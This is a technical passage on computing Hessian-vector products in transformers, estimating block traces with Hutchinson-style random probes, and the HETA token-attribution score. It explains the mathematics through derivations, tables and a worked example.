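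An exact HVP in 16-bit arithmetic also has rounding errors, but it doesn't divide them by a small step. Zhang and Wang keep their gradients in float32 even when the rest of the model runs in lower precision. They report that finite-difference HVPs failed on Pythia-410M in a name-completion task with unusually large replacements. The exact HVP also did worse than the plain gradient estimate in this task, so the failure isn't strong evidence against finite differences in particular. Finite differences are still useful for testing code on a small model in high precision, and JAX includes a function that checks derivatives this way up to any order.

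### Fused attention kernels

Most current models compute attention with a fused kernel, a single GPU program that combines several operations. FlashAttention, the best-known design, processes the attention matrix in small tiles and never writes the whole matrix to the GPU's main memory. Its backward pass is another hand-written kernel, which recomputes the tiles as needed. PyTorch uses this backward kernel to differentiate the forward one but has no rule for differentiating the backward kernel, even though softmax attention is smooth and so has second derivatives.

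Computing Hessian-vector products through PyTorch's accelerated attention kernels can fail because the derivative of their backward pass is not implemented. In the forum thread *2nd derivative for attn is not working*, a user reports that code that worked in PyTorch 1.13.0 fails in version 2.1.0 with an error saying that the derivative of the efficient-attention backward pass "is not implemented". In another thread, *RuntimeError*, a user computing Hessian-vector products for a GPT model reports the same failure with the flash-attention kernel. The gap remained as of September 2026. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) states that none of the accelerated versions of PyTorch's built-in attention function supports double backward.

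The usual workaround is to switch to PyTorch's "math" backend, which computes attention with ordinary matrix operations that PyTorch can differentiate repeatedly. A PyTorch tutorial shows how to select it by wrapping the attention call in `sdpa_kernel(SDPBackend.MATH)`. Writing the attention layer in plain operations, as one reply in the first thread suggests, has the same effect. Both approaches go back to storing the full attention matrices in memory. Givans and colleagues tested the math backend on a single attention layer with 12 heads and a batch of four, using an 80-gigabyte A100. It took 5 milliseconds at 512 tokens and 266 milliseconds at 4,096, and ran out of memory at 8,192.

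FlashBoB is a kernel that computes the exact derivative for the missing step. Differentiating the softmax's backward pass introduces two additional numbers for each query, both of which depend on the query's whole row of the attention matrix. A straightforward tiled version would go over the data four times. Givans and colleagues show that the two numbers enter the results only through simple corrections, which the kernel can apply after summing everything else. It therefore needs one pass over the rows and one over the columns, and stores only the two numbers per query in between.

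A complete second-order step on Llama 3.2 1B with 4,096 tokens took 247 milliseconds and 40 gibibytes of memory with FlashBoB, compared with 653 milliseconds and 153 gibibytes with the math backend. At the 512 tokens used in HETA's experiments, memory is much less of a concern and the math backend is adequate. For models whose query heads share keys and values, as Llama's do, FlashBoB's current code supports only bfloat16 and cannot handle sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to recent ones.

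Other kernels support forward mode. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for attention: if S holds the scores, P the attention weights, V the values and O = PV the output, and a dot marks a rate of change along the chosen direction, then

Ȯ = PV̇ + (P ⊙ Ṡ)V − a ⊙ O,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and a is each row's average of Ṡ, weighted by P. *Channel Match* (2026) describes a similar kernel whose memory grows only in proportion to the number of tokens and which runs at 30,000 tokens, where PyTorch's standard forward-mode function runs out of memory. These kernels differentiate attention's output. A full HVP also requires the derivative of its backward pass, for which a package by Morehead, *jvp flash attention*, advertises support for second-order derivatives.

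### The parts of the log-probability's Hessian

An HVP of the log-probability combines curvature from the network with curvature from the final softmax. To separate them, start with the gradient:

∇log p_target = ∇z_target − Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ.

Both factors in the last sum depend on the input, so differentiating it again gives two terms. One is Σₖ pₖ∇²zₖ. The other contains the change in the probabilities, ∇pₖ = pₖ(∇zₖ − m), where m = Σₗ pₗ∇zₗ is the average logit gradient. Summing ∇zₖ(∇pₖ)' over the vocabulary gives Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ∇zₖ' − mm'. This equals J'(diag(p) − pp')J, which confirms the earlier formula:

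∇² log p_target = ∇²z_target − Σₖ pₖ∇²zₖ − J'(diag(p) − pp')J.

The first two terms give the difference between the target logit's curvature and the probability-weighted average curvature of all the logits. The last term, the Gauss-Newton part, doesn't depend on which output token is being explained.

The Gauss-Newton part can be nonzero even where the gradient is zero, as in this example with three possible output tokens. Their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first is the target, and one input coordinate x changes their logits at constant rates of 0, 2 and −3. The probability-weighted average rate is 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0, which equals the target's own rate, so the target's log-probability has zero gradient. The Gauss-Newton part gives it a second derivative of −(0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 9) = −3, so moving x by 0.5 in either direction should lower the log-probability by about 0.375. The exact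 falls are 0.308 when x increases and 0.410 when it decreases. In both cases, one non-target token gains more probability than the other loses.

### A curvature score made of gradients

Many curvature scores use the trace of a token's diagonal block. For the Gauss-Newton part without its minus sign, this trace has a simple form. Write ∇ᵢ for the gradient with respect to token i's embedding and mᵢ for the average of the logit gradients there. Then

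trace = Σₖ pₖ‖∇ᵢzₖ − mᵢ‖² = Σₖ pₖ‖∇ᵢ log pₖ‖²,

because ∇ᵢzₖ − mᵢ is exactly the gradient of log pₖ. The trace is the expected squared length of the log-probability gradient when one draws the output token from the model's own prediction. In statistics this is the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a distribution is to a change in its parameters, here the token's embedding.

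The trace of the Gauss-Newton part can be estimated with ordinary backpropagation by sampling an output token from the model's prediction, computing the gradient of its log-probability, squaring the gradient's length at each input token, and averaging over several samples. Multiplying the Gauss-Newton part by a vector v doesn't require double differentiation either. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the input embeddings, and p the vector of output probabilities. Forward mode gives u = Jv, elementwise arithmetic gives w = p ⊙ u − p(p·u), and one backward pass gives J'w. The forward-mode attention kernels are sufficient for this.

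Replacing the Hessian with its Gauss-Newton part, as HETA optionally does, turns a second-order score into a first-order one. Among the cases that motivated using curvature, it also misses those where the logits' own gradients vanish. Suppose there are two output tokens and the target's logit exceeds the other by s = x². At x = 0, the gradient of s is zero, so the Gauss-Newton part is zero. The true second derivative of the log-probability is 1, and it comes entirely from the network's second derivatives, which the replacement leaves out.

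With two possible output tokens, the Gauss-Newton surrogate ranks input tokens in the same order as gradient saliency. The gradient of the target's log-probability at input token i has length (1 − p)‖∇ᵢs‖, and the Gauss-Newton trace is p(1 − p)‖∇ᵢs‖². Because p is the same for every input token, both increase with ‖∇ᵢs‖ alone. The rankings can differ only when at least three output tokens have nonzero probability.

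### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues build token scores on this Fisher quantity. Let W be the unembedding matrix and y the final hidden state. The matrix F = W'(diag(p) − pp')W describes how sensitive the prediction is to changes in y, and it follows directly from the logits without another pass through the network. With λᵣ and uᵣ as its eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and Jᵢ now meaning the derivative of y with respect to token i's embedding, the Gauss-Newton trace becomes

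Σᵣ λᵣ‖uᵣ'Jᵢ‖².

Each term requires one backward pass, which gives the scores of all input tokens at once. Fisher Scope keeps only the leading direction and scores each token by ‖u₁'Jᵢ‖. On Llama-3.2 1B, that direction accounted for about 37 per cent of F's trace on average, and ten directions for 65 per cent. The score thus discards much of the Fisher information, apart from anything it misses about the network's curvature.

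Fisher Scope has a companion, Temperature Scope, which differentiates the length of y. A longer y stretches all the logits and makes the prediction more confident. Neither score uses the identity of the target token, and yet both did well when Liu and colleagues zeroed the highest-scoring input tokens. Across six models and two tasks, the best of the three Scopes significantly beat the better of IG and gradient-times-input in 10 of 12 comparisons. (Their gradient-times-input takes the length of the elementwise product, not the signed dot product.)

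These results are weak evidence for curvature. Temperature Scope, which had the two largest margins, is a plain gradient of the hidden state's length. On Qwen2.5 3B in last-word prediction, it scored −1.55, against −1.41 for Fisher Scope and −1.39 for gradient-times-input, where more negative is better. Liu and colleagues also used the same passages to pick the best of three Scopes and the best of only two baselines as they did to run the significance tests. The scores also depend on how tokens are removed. With padding embeddings instead of zeros, every method scored −0.80 or −0.81 on Gemma-3 1B in last-word prediction.

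Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that shift the whole prediction are largely the same tokens its likely outcomes depend on. The two-outcome formula is consistent with this, since the target-blind score and gradient saliency agree exactly in that case.

### Explaining the logit instead

Switching from the log-probability to the logit changes one line of the code, to `f = logits[last][target]`. The Hessian is then just ∇²z_target, without the Gauss-Newton part or the comparison with the other logits. In the example with three output tokens, the target's logit doesn't depend on x, so its gradient and Hessian are zero, even though moving x makes the target less likely.

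A logit can also have curvature that doesn't affect the prediction. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that amount depends nonlinearly on the input, its Hessian is added to ∇²z_target. This shared term cancels in the Hessian of the log-probability, which subtracts the probability-weighted average of the log
 Hessians. It also cancels in the Hessian of the difference between the target's logit and a rival's, which has no Gauss-Newton term.

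Bolshim and Kugaevskikh note that a logit has no curvature if every operation in the network is locally a linear function of its inputs plus a constant. Simple ReLU classifiers satisfy this condition, so the Hessian of their log-probability has a closed form. Transformers do not satisfy it, because attention multiplies activations together and normalisation divides by their size.

Zhang and Wang measured how the choice of output affects estimates of the effect of replacing single neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M. The gradient's relative error was 33 per cent for the logit, 39 per cent for a logit difference and 41 per cent for the log-probability. Adding the HVP term reduced these errors to 9, 12 and 15 per cent. They attribute the larger remaining error for the log-probability to the softmax, because the second-order term captures only part of its curvature. The softmax may account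 for a smaller share of the error when the change is in an input embedding, because that change passes through every layer, while a change to a last-layer neuron passes through very little of the network.

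## Estimating a trace with random probes: the Hutchinson estimator and its noise

An exact block trace takes thousands of HVPs, so practical methods use the Hutchinson estimator, which multiplies H by a random probe vector r, takes the dot product of the result with r, and averages this number, r'Hr, over several independent probes. Girard proposed the estimator in 1987 and Hutchinson developed it two years later (Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa, *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, 2026). Physicists had used versions of it in the 1970s. The average converges to the true trace for any Hessian as the number of probes grows, but a single probe can be far off, especially when positive and negative curvatures nearly cancel in the trace.

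### Mean and variance

Write h_ab for the single entry of H in row a and column b. The entries of r are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the expected value of r_a r_b is 1 if a = b and 0 otherwise. Therefore

r'Hr = Σₐ Σ_b h_ab r_a r_b,

E[r'Hr] = Σₐ h_aa = tr H.

The argument doesn't use the signs of the eigenvalues, so the estimator is unbiased whether H bends up, down or both ways.

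The variance depends on the kind of probe. A Rademacher probe has entries of +1 or −1, so r_a² is always 1 and the diagonal entries contribute exactly their sum every time. All the noise is in the remaining part, 2Σ h_ab r_a r_b, where the sum runs over pairs with a < b. The products r_a r_b have mean 0 and variance 1, and different pairs are uncorrelated. The variance of one probe is therefore

4 Σ_{a<b} h_ab² = 2(‖H‖_F² − Σₐ h_aa²).

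A Gaussian probe r has independent standard normal entries, and rotating the axes doesn't change its distribution. Taking the eigenvectors of H as axes gives r'Hr = Σₖ λₖgₖ², where the λₖ are the eigenvalues and the gₖ are independent standard normal numbers. Each gₖ² has variance 2, so the variance of the estimate from one probe is 2Σₖ λₖ² = 2‖H‖_F².

The matrix H = [3 1; 1 1] is small enough to check by hand. Its trace is 4. The probes (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, and the probes (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. No Rademacher probe ever returns the right answer, but the average is 4 and every probe misses by exactly 2. The formula agrees: the squared entries sum to 12, those on the diagonal to 10, and 2 × (12 − 10) = 4 is the square of 2. A Gaussian probe has variance 24, or a standard deviation of 4.9. A standard error of 10 per cent of the trace would take 25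 Rademacher probes or 150 Gaussian ones. (For a matrix this small, two exact products with (1, 0) and (0, 1) are obviously better.)

Averaging m probes divides the variance by m, so the typical error falls only as 1/√m. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa point out that each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes about a hundred times the work, and they regard the method as a way to get a crude estimate.

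How much Rademacher probes reduce the variance depends on the coordinate axes. For x² − y², with x and y in the same token's embedding, the Hessian is diag(2, −2) and every Rademacher probe returns the correct trace of 0. In the rotated coordinates used earlier, the same function is 2uv, and every probe returns 4 or −4. There is no particular reason to expect a transformer's embedding coordinates to line up with the Hessian's eigenvectors, so the reduction may be small. A third option is to rescale each Gaussian probe to length √n, where n is the size of the matrix. The variance is then 2n/(n + 2) times the sum of the squared differences between the eigenvalues and their mean, so it is small when the eigenvalues are similar. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa prefer Rademacher or fixed-length probes to Gaussian ones, and advise against probes with only one nonzero entry.

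### One token at a time, or all tokens at once

An attribution method needs the trace of each token's diagonal block Hᵢᵢ, and there are two ways to estimate it. The direct way uses a probe that is random in token i's block and zero everywhere else. The dot product of the probe and its HVP is then rᵢ'Hᵢᵢrᵢ, the Hutchinson estimator for that block, which is unbiased by the proof above. With m probes for each of T tokens, this takes T·m HVPs, or 5,120 for 512 tokens and ten probes each.

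The alternative fills the whole vector r with random entries, computes Hr once, and reads off one number for each token, rᵢ'(Hr)ᵢ. This takes m HVPs in total, however long the prompt is. Writing out the product shows what the number contains:

sᵢ = rᵢ'Hᵢᵢrᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} rᵢ'Hᵢⱼrⱼ.

The first term has expected value tr Hᵢᵢ. In the second, rᵢ and rⱼ are independent and have mean zero, so its expected value is zero and sᵢ is unbiased too. But the second term does add noise. It is a sum of entries of the cross blocks, each multiplied by a product of two different probe entries. These products have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other and with the first term, so

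Var(sᵢ) = Vᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} ‖Hᵢⱼ‖_F²,

where Vᵢ is the variance from probing block i alone.

If the two coordinates of H = [3 1; 1 1] are two tokens, probing one block at a time gives their exact scores, 3 and 1. With the shared probe (1, 1), Hr is (4, 2) and the scores are 4 and 2. With (1, −1), Hr is (2, 0) and the scores are 2 and 0. These average to the correct 3 and 1, but each score is off by 1 because of the interaction between the tokens. For the product xy, both diagonal blocks are zero, yet a shared probe gives both tokens a score of 1 or both a score of −1.

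For the same total number of HVPs, the shared probe is usually the better choice. With B products, it averages B estimates for every token, while the block-by-block method averages only B/T. The variance for token i is (Vᵢ + Σ_{j≠i}‖Hᵢⱼ‖_F²)/B with shared probes and T·Vᵢ/B with the block-by-block method, so sharing is better unless the cross blocks add more than (T − 1)Vᵢ. Even if every cross block had the same Frobenius norm as the diagonal ones, sharing Gaussian probes would roughly halve the variance for a long prompt. Sharing can be worse for tokens with a small diagonal block and strong interactions, because the noise from other tokens is large relative to their own signal.

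A compromise is to divide the tokens into groups and probe one group at a time, so that only cross blocks within the group add noise. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa describe this as stochastic probing and use it for matrices whose entries shrink away from the diagonal. With 16 groups made of every sixteenth token, ten probes per group take 160 HVPs, regardless of prompt length. But each group gets only a sixteenth of the probes, so grouping improves the estimate for the same number of HVPs only if the noise per probe falls by more than a factor of 16. It doesn't fall that much if interactions are equally strong at all distances. Attention can link distant tokens, so whether interactions weaken quickly with distance needs to be checked for each model and prompt.

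### Why mixed signs are the hard case

Suppose a token's block has d = 4,096 eigenvalues, all of magnitude λ but possibly of different signs. The signs affect the trace but not the squared Frobenius norm, which is 4,096λ². The estimate from one Gaussian probe therefore has a standard deviation of √8,192 λ, or about 90λ, whatever the trace is.

| Positive eigenvalues | Negative eigenvalues | Trace | Error of one probe, as a share of the trace | Probes for 10% accuracy |
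|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0 | 4,096λ | 2% | 1 |
| 3,072 | 1,024 | 2,048λ | 4% | 1 |
| 2,304 | 1,792 | 512λ | 18% | 4 |
| 2,080 | 2,016 | 64λ | 141% | 200 |

One probe is enough when three quarters of the eigenvalues agree in sign, but it is nearly useless when there are almost as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. The last row is an ordinary case, because the trace is typically about 64λ in size if a fair coin decides each sign. Estimating such a trace for each of 512 tokens, one block at a time, would take about 102,000 HVPs.

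Other probes help only where estimation is already easy. If every eigenvalue equals λ, the block is λ times the identity matrix, and a Rademacher or fixed-length probe gives its trace exactly. In the last row, the eigenvalues lie far from their mean, so the fixed-length formula still gives noise of about 90λ. Rademacher probes do no better if the axes are randomly oriented relative to the eigenvectors, because the squared diagonal entries excluded from their variance then sum to only about 3λ², out of 4,096λ².

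The length of Hr avoids the cancellation. Since H is symmetric, ‖Hr‖² = r'H²r, which is the Hutchinson estimator applied to H². The eigenvalues of H² are the squares λₖ², so none is negative, and

E‖Hr‖² = tr H² = ‖H‖_F².

In all four rows of the table, one Rademacher probe gives exactly 4,096λ². For any H and any of the three kinds of probe, the relative error of the estimated squared norm is at most √(2/m). The worst case is a Hessian with a single nonzero eigenvalue and Gaussian probes. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa also show that with two Gaussian probes, the chance that the estimate is less than a tenth of the true norm is below 1 per cent.

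The squared norm of token i's part of Hr has expected value Σⱼ‖Hᵢⱼ‖_F², which includes token i's diagonal block and all its cross blocks. Unlike with the trace, the bound of √(2/m) holds for each token separately even when tokens share a probe, so one token with very large curvature doesn't make the others' estimates unreliable. The number of probes needed to keep every token within a fixed relative error grows only with the logarithm of the number of rows. For xy, this score is 1 for each token on every probe, so it detects the interaction that the trace misses. However, it can't separate interactions from a token's own curvature.

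Estimating the norm of token i's diagonal block requires probing that block alone, as HETA does. The rest of the same Hessian-vector product (HVP) gives the norms of the token's cross blocks, so no further HVPs are needed. Both norms need few probes because they don't depend on the sign of the curvature.

### Hutch++, XTrace and the spectrum they need

If a handful of eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, most of the noise in r'Hr comes from them. One can find their directions, compute the curvature there exactly, and use random probes only for what remains. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) explains this as a control variate, a standard Monte Carlo device: subtract a similar quantity with a known value, estimate the difference, and add the known value back. Meyer, Musco and colleagues (2020), in *Hutch++*, turned the idea into a simple algorithm that spends a third of its m products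 on each step:

```
S = random signs, n rows, m/3 columns
Q = orthonormal basis of H S         # m/3 products
captured = trace(Q' (H Q))           # m/3 products
G = random signs, n rows, m/3 columns
G = G - Q (Q' G)                     # remove the captured directions
rest = trace(G' (H G)) / (m/3)       # m/3 products
estimate = captured + rest
```

Multiplying random vectors by H stretches them along the directions with the largest eigenvalues, so the columns of Q roughly span those directions. The estimate is still unbiased because the probes in G are independent of Q.

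For a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, Meyer and colleagues prove that a relative error of ε can be reached with on the order of 1/ε matrix-vector products, instead of the 1/ε² that the Hutchinson estimator needs. They also prove that no method based on such products can do much better on every such matrix. Their test matrices had 5,000 eigenvalues, equal to 1, 1/2ᶜ, 1/3ᶜ and so on. With c = 2, the Frobenius norm is 63 per cent of the trace, so the Hutchinson estimator would need about 80 Gaussian probes for 10 per cent accuracy, and capturing the top directions helps a great deal. With c = 0.5, the Frobenius norm is only 2 per cent of the trace, and one probe is enough for the same accuracy.

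When the eigenvalues have mixed signs, the guarantee is weaker because it bounds the error by a fraction ε of the nuclear norm, the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values, instead of a fraction ε of the trace. In the last row of the table, the nuclear norm is 4,096λ and the trace is 64λ, so the guarantee is 64 times looser relative to the trace. The spectrum is also flat, so no directions are worth capturing. With 200 products, Hutch++ removes about 67 of the 4,096 directions and has only 67 probes left for the rest. Its standard error is about 11λ, or 17 per cent of the trace, compared with 10 per cent for 200 ordinary probes.

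Hutch++ can still work well when eigenvalues have mixed signs, if their magnitudes fall quickly. Suppose one eigenvalue is 1,000λ and the other 4,095 have magnitude λ, with signs that nearly balance. The trace is about 1,000λ, and a single Gaussian probe has an error of about 142 per cent. Removing the large direction reduces the error to about 9 per cent.

Epperly, Tropp and Webber (*XTrace*, 2023) noticed that Hutch++ wastes information by using some random vectors only to find directions and others only as probes. XTrace draws m/2 random vectors, uses each in turn as the probe with directions found from the others, and averages the m/2 estimates. Each estimate is unbiased because its probe played no part in choosing the directions. Some linear algebra keeps the total to m products. A companion method, XNysTrace, uses a different approximation that needs only one product per direction but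 requires a matrix with no negative eigenvalues.

These methods can be far more accurate than the Hutchinson estimator when the eigenvalues drop sharply. On a matrix from quantum physics with 262,144 rows, Epperly, Tropp and Webber found that with ten products, all these methods had errors five orders of magnitude below the Hutchinson estimator's. With 40 products, XTrace was 240 times as accurate as Hutch++, and XNysTrace was 2,400 times as accurate as Hutch++. The gains were this large because the matrix's twentieth eigenvalue is 4,600 times smaller than its nineteenth. On a test matrix whose eigenvalues ran evenly from 3 down to 1, these methods had no such advantage.

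Methods for estimating a matrix's whole diagonal are more relevant to scoring many tokens. The classical estimator, which Bekas, Kokiopoulou and Saad proposed in 2007, multiplies r and Hr entry by entry and averages over Rademacher probes. Summing the result over token i's coordinates gives the shared-probe score sᵢ, so this estimator has the same noise from other tokens. XDiag, also from Epperly, Tropp and Webber, adds the leave-one-out step. It was five orders of magnitude more accurate after 200 products on a network of 2,361 yeast proteins, whose matrix had a hundredth singular value a million times smaller than its first. Summing XDiag's diagonal estimates within each token would give every block trace from one set of products.

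Later work improves these methods, but they still need a favourable spectrum. *Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation* (2021) automates the split between directions and probes to meet an error target. *Two Variations on the XTrace Algorithm* (2025) lowers XTrace's variance further without adding bias, partly by averaging its output over random rotations of the test vectors. *Stochastic trace estimation for positive trace-class operators* (Bujanović, Grubišić and colleagues, 2026) extends Hutchinson and Hutch++ to infinite-dimensional problems, again for operators without negative eigenvalues. The numbers of captured directions in the table come from *Global Lanczos with stochastic error correction for trace estimation of matrix functions* (2026), except those for the Hutchinson estimator, which captures none, and XDiag, whose number follows from its formula.

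| Method | Directions captured with m products | Spectrum on which it does well |
|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson | none | Similar sizes, mostly one sign |
| Hutch++ | about m/3 | A few large eigenvalues of either sign |
| XTrace | about m/2 | The same |
| XNysTrace | about m | Fast decay and no negative eigenvalues |
| XDiag, for all tokens at once | fewer than m/2 | A few large singular values in the whole matrix |

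The Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian of a language model's score with respect to its input embeddings probably has such a spectrum. Its eigenvalues all share a sign, and its rank is at most d, although the whole matrix has Td rows, because the logits depend on the input only through the d numbers of the final hidden state. Liu and colleagues also found a large share of the Fisher matrix's trace in its leading direction, which suggests fast decay. Neither the rank bound nor this finding shows whether the spectrum decays quickly for one token's block, which has only d rows.

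The part that comes from the network's second derivatives can have mixed signs and is harder to predict. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh define a "GN-Gap", the ratio of this part's Frobenius norm to that of the Gauss-Newton part. Their largest network was ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, so their measurements are weak evidence of the two parts' relative size in a language model.

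Attention is one likely source of mixed signs among the Hessian's eigenvalues. The Hessian of a first-layer attention score eᵢ'Meⱼ contains only the cross block M and its transpose, so its nonzero eigenvalues are the nonzero singular values of M, each appearing with both signs. These pairs cancel in the trace but increase the estimator's variance. One head contributes a limited number of them, because the rank of M is at most the dimension of the head's query vector. Many heads and layers could still produce a large number of eigenvalues with similar magnitudes and balanced signs.

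It is therefore safest to assume that a block's spectrum is unsuitable for Hutch++ until a test shows otherwise. The eigenvalues of the small matrix Q'HQ, which Hutch++ computes anyway, can serve as that test. If they fall steeply in size, removing the directions in Q is worthwhile, but if they are all similar, ordinary probes make better use of the same matrix-vector products.

### Choosing the number of probes

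The spread of a token's readings gives an estimate of the error in their average. If the readings are x₁ to x_m and their average is x̄, the estimated variance of x̄ is Σₖ(xₖ − x̄)²/(m(m − 1)). Epperly, Tropp and Webber use a similar formula for XTrace and keep doubling m until the estimated error is below a chosen fraction of the trace. In a physics test, their error estimates were within a factor of 3.2 of the true errors. But this stopping rule is a poor one for curvature scores, because a token whose positive and negative curvatures cancel may never meet it.

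An attribution method usually needs the order of the tokens more than the exact traces. A split-half check tests that order directly:

1. Choose an even number of probes, such as m = 16, and store every token's reading from every probe.
2. Average the first half of the readings for each token, and separately the second half.
3. Rank the tokens by each average and compute the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.
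4. If it is too low, double m, keep the old readings and repeat. Once it is high enough, use the average over all the probes as the score.

The correlation required depends on the use, but 0.9 is a reasonable target. The correlation rises with the number of probes, m. If S is the variance of the true traces across tokens and N is the noise variance of one probe, the expected correlation between the two halves is about S/(S + 2N/m), and the correlation between the full average and the true traces is about √(S/(S + N/m)). Both formulas are for Pearson correlations and hold only roughly for rank correlations.

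Suppose every token has a block of 4,096 eigenvalues of size λ with random signs. The true traces then vary across tokens with a standard deviation of about 64λ, while estimating one block's trace with a single Gaussian probe gives a standard error of about 90λ.

| Probes per token | Correlation between halves | Correlation of the full average with the true traces |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
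| 16 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.995 |

A good ranking needs 36 probes here, far fewer than the 200 needed for an accurate trace of size 64λ. The formula can also be used to predict from a small trial how many probes a higher correlation would need. Raising the correlation r from 0.5 to 0.9 takes nine times as many probes, because r/(1 − r) rises from 1 to 9.

Probing 512 tokens separately with 36 probes each takes 18,432 HVPs. Shared probes are noisier, but 128 of them reach the same correlation if each cross block has a tenth of the diagonal block's Frobenius norm. If the cross blocks are as large as the diagonal ones, reaching it takes about 9,200 shared probes. Running the check with shared probes on a few prompts takes little compute and can show which case is closer.

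Each half should average the signed readings, because taking absolute values first can make noise look like a stable signal. For xy, every shared probe gives both tokens a reading of magnitude 1, so averaging the magnitudes gives 1 in both halves even though the true traces are zero. Taking absolute values after averaging causes a milder version of the problem. A token with zero trace but a large norm gets a large positive score from the noise left in each half, so it tends to rank high in both.

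When hundreds of tokens in a long prompt have almost no curvature, their random order can lower the correlation even if the halves agree on the important tokens. Comparing the ten highest-ranked tokens in each half is then more informative. Agreement on either measure rules out only probe noise, because both halves share any error from the model, the numerical precision or the choice of score.

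## HETA: a token score built on block curvature

HETA probes one token's block of the Hessian at a time with random signs, as the Hutchinson estimator does, then adds up the absolute values in the Hessian-vector product. The result behaves like a norm rather than an estimate of the trace. A token's score combines this curvature term with the attention that flows from the token and the effect of masking it. Pramanik and colleagues presented the method in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, an earlier workshop paper by Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, described it under the name HEAT, with the same formulas and theorems.

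### The score and its parts

The score of input token i is

Mᵢ(βSᵢ + γIᵢ),

where M is a gate computed from attention, S measures curvature and I measures the effect of masking. The weights β and γ are both 0.5 in the main experiments.

The gate starts from attention rollout, an older method that multiplies attention weights along each path through the layers and adds up the paths. HETA keeps only the paths that end where the model predicts the target. For each layer and head, it multiplies token i's rollout weight by the size of the vector that the head copies from that token, measured as the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. It adds these products over all layers and heads, then divides each token's result by the total for all tokens, so the gates sum to 1.

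The curvature term uses m probe vectors r₁ to r_m, whose entries are +1 or −1 at random in token i's block and zero elsewhere:

Sᵢ = (1/m) Σₖ ‖ΠᵢHΠᵢrₖ‖₁.

Here H is the Hessian of the target's log-probability, Πᵢ keeps token i's entries and drops the rest, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values.

The masking term is the KL divergence between the model's prediction for the full prompt and its prediction with token i masked. The mask can be a zero vector, an average embedding or a special placeholder. In outline, the algorithm is:

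```
p = next-token probabilities for the full prompt
M = attention flow to the last position, scaled to sum to 1
for each token i:
    S = 0
    for k = 1 to m:
        r = random signs in block i, zeros elsewhere
        S = S + sum(abs(block i of H r)) / m
    q = next-token probabilities with token i masked
    I = sum(p * log(p / q))
    score[i] = M[i] * (0.5 * S + 0.5 * I)
```

Of the terms M, S and I, only S depends on which output token is the target, because it contains that token's log-probability, though Pramanik and colleagues call the score "target-conditioned". M uses only attention weights and value vectors, and I compares whole distributions. If one replaces the Hessian with its Gauss-Newton part, S loses that dependence too, and HETA gives the same scores whichever token is the target.

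### A short prompt, worked through

This example uses the prompt "hat stuck in a" and the target "bush", based on the end of one of Pramanik and colleagues' example texts. The numbers are invented for a tiny model with one attention head and two coordinates per embedding. The head's attention weights on the four prompt tokens are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the sizes of the vectors it copies are 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. Multiplying each weight by the matching size gives 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, and dividing these products by their sum, 1.5, gives the gates.

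With the full prompt, the model predicts "bush" with probability 0.6, "tree" with 0.3 and anything else with 0.1. The table gives the probabilities of these three outcomes after masking each token, and S averages over all four possible probes.

| Token | Gate M | Diagonal block of H | S | Prediction when masked | I | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hat | 0.40 | [0.6 0; 0 −0.6] | 1.2 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.245 |
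| stuck | 0.40 | [0.3 0.1; 0.1 0.1] | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.200 |
| in | 0.07 | [0.1 0; 0 0.1] | 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.016 |
| a | 0.13 | [−0.5 0; 0 −0.3] | 0.8 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.057 |

For "stuck", the probe (1, 1) gives the product (0.4, 0.2) and a reading of 0.6, while (1, −1) gives (0.2, 0) and a reading of 0.2. The other two probes flip the signs but give the same readings, so the average is 0.4.

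Masking alone would rank "stuck" first and "hat" last, but HETA ranks "hat" first because its block has large entries, even though they cancel in the trace. Masking "a" leaves the probability of "bush" at exactly 0.6, but I is above zero because the other probabilities change.

The order of the top two tokens also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Suppose the model stored every embedding at twice the length and halved it before the first layer. Its predictions, gates and masking effects would stay the same, but every second derivative would be a quarter as large. "Stuck" would then score 0.140 and "hat" 0.065. Setting β = γ therefore doesn't give curvature and masking equal influence. Pramanik and colleagues refer to normalisations of S and I in one of their theorems but don't define those normalisations.

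### What S estimates

Let A be token i's diagonal block and r the part of the probe inside it. Entry a of the product Ar is

yₐ = Σ_b A_ab r_b,

a sum of fixed numbers with random signs. Its mean is zero and its variance is Σ_b A_ab², which is ℓₐ², the squared length of row a. The average size of yₐ can't exceed its root mean square, so E|yₐ| ≤ ℓₐ. Khintchine's inequality gives a lower limit. For any sum of this kind, E|yₐ| ≥ ℓₐ/√2. Adding up the rows,

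(1/√2) Σₐ ℓₐ ≤ E[Sᵢ] ≤ Σₐ ℓₐ.

S therefore estimates the sum of the block's row lengths to within a factor of 1.41. A row with one nonzero entry reaches the upper limit, because the sign doesn't change the entry's size. A row with two equal entries reaches the lower limit. For the row (1, 1), |yₐ| is 2 or 0 with equal chance, so it averages 1, while the row's length is √2. If a row has many entries of similar size, yₐ is close to normally distributed and |yₐ| averages about 0.80ℓₐ.

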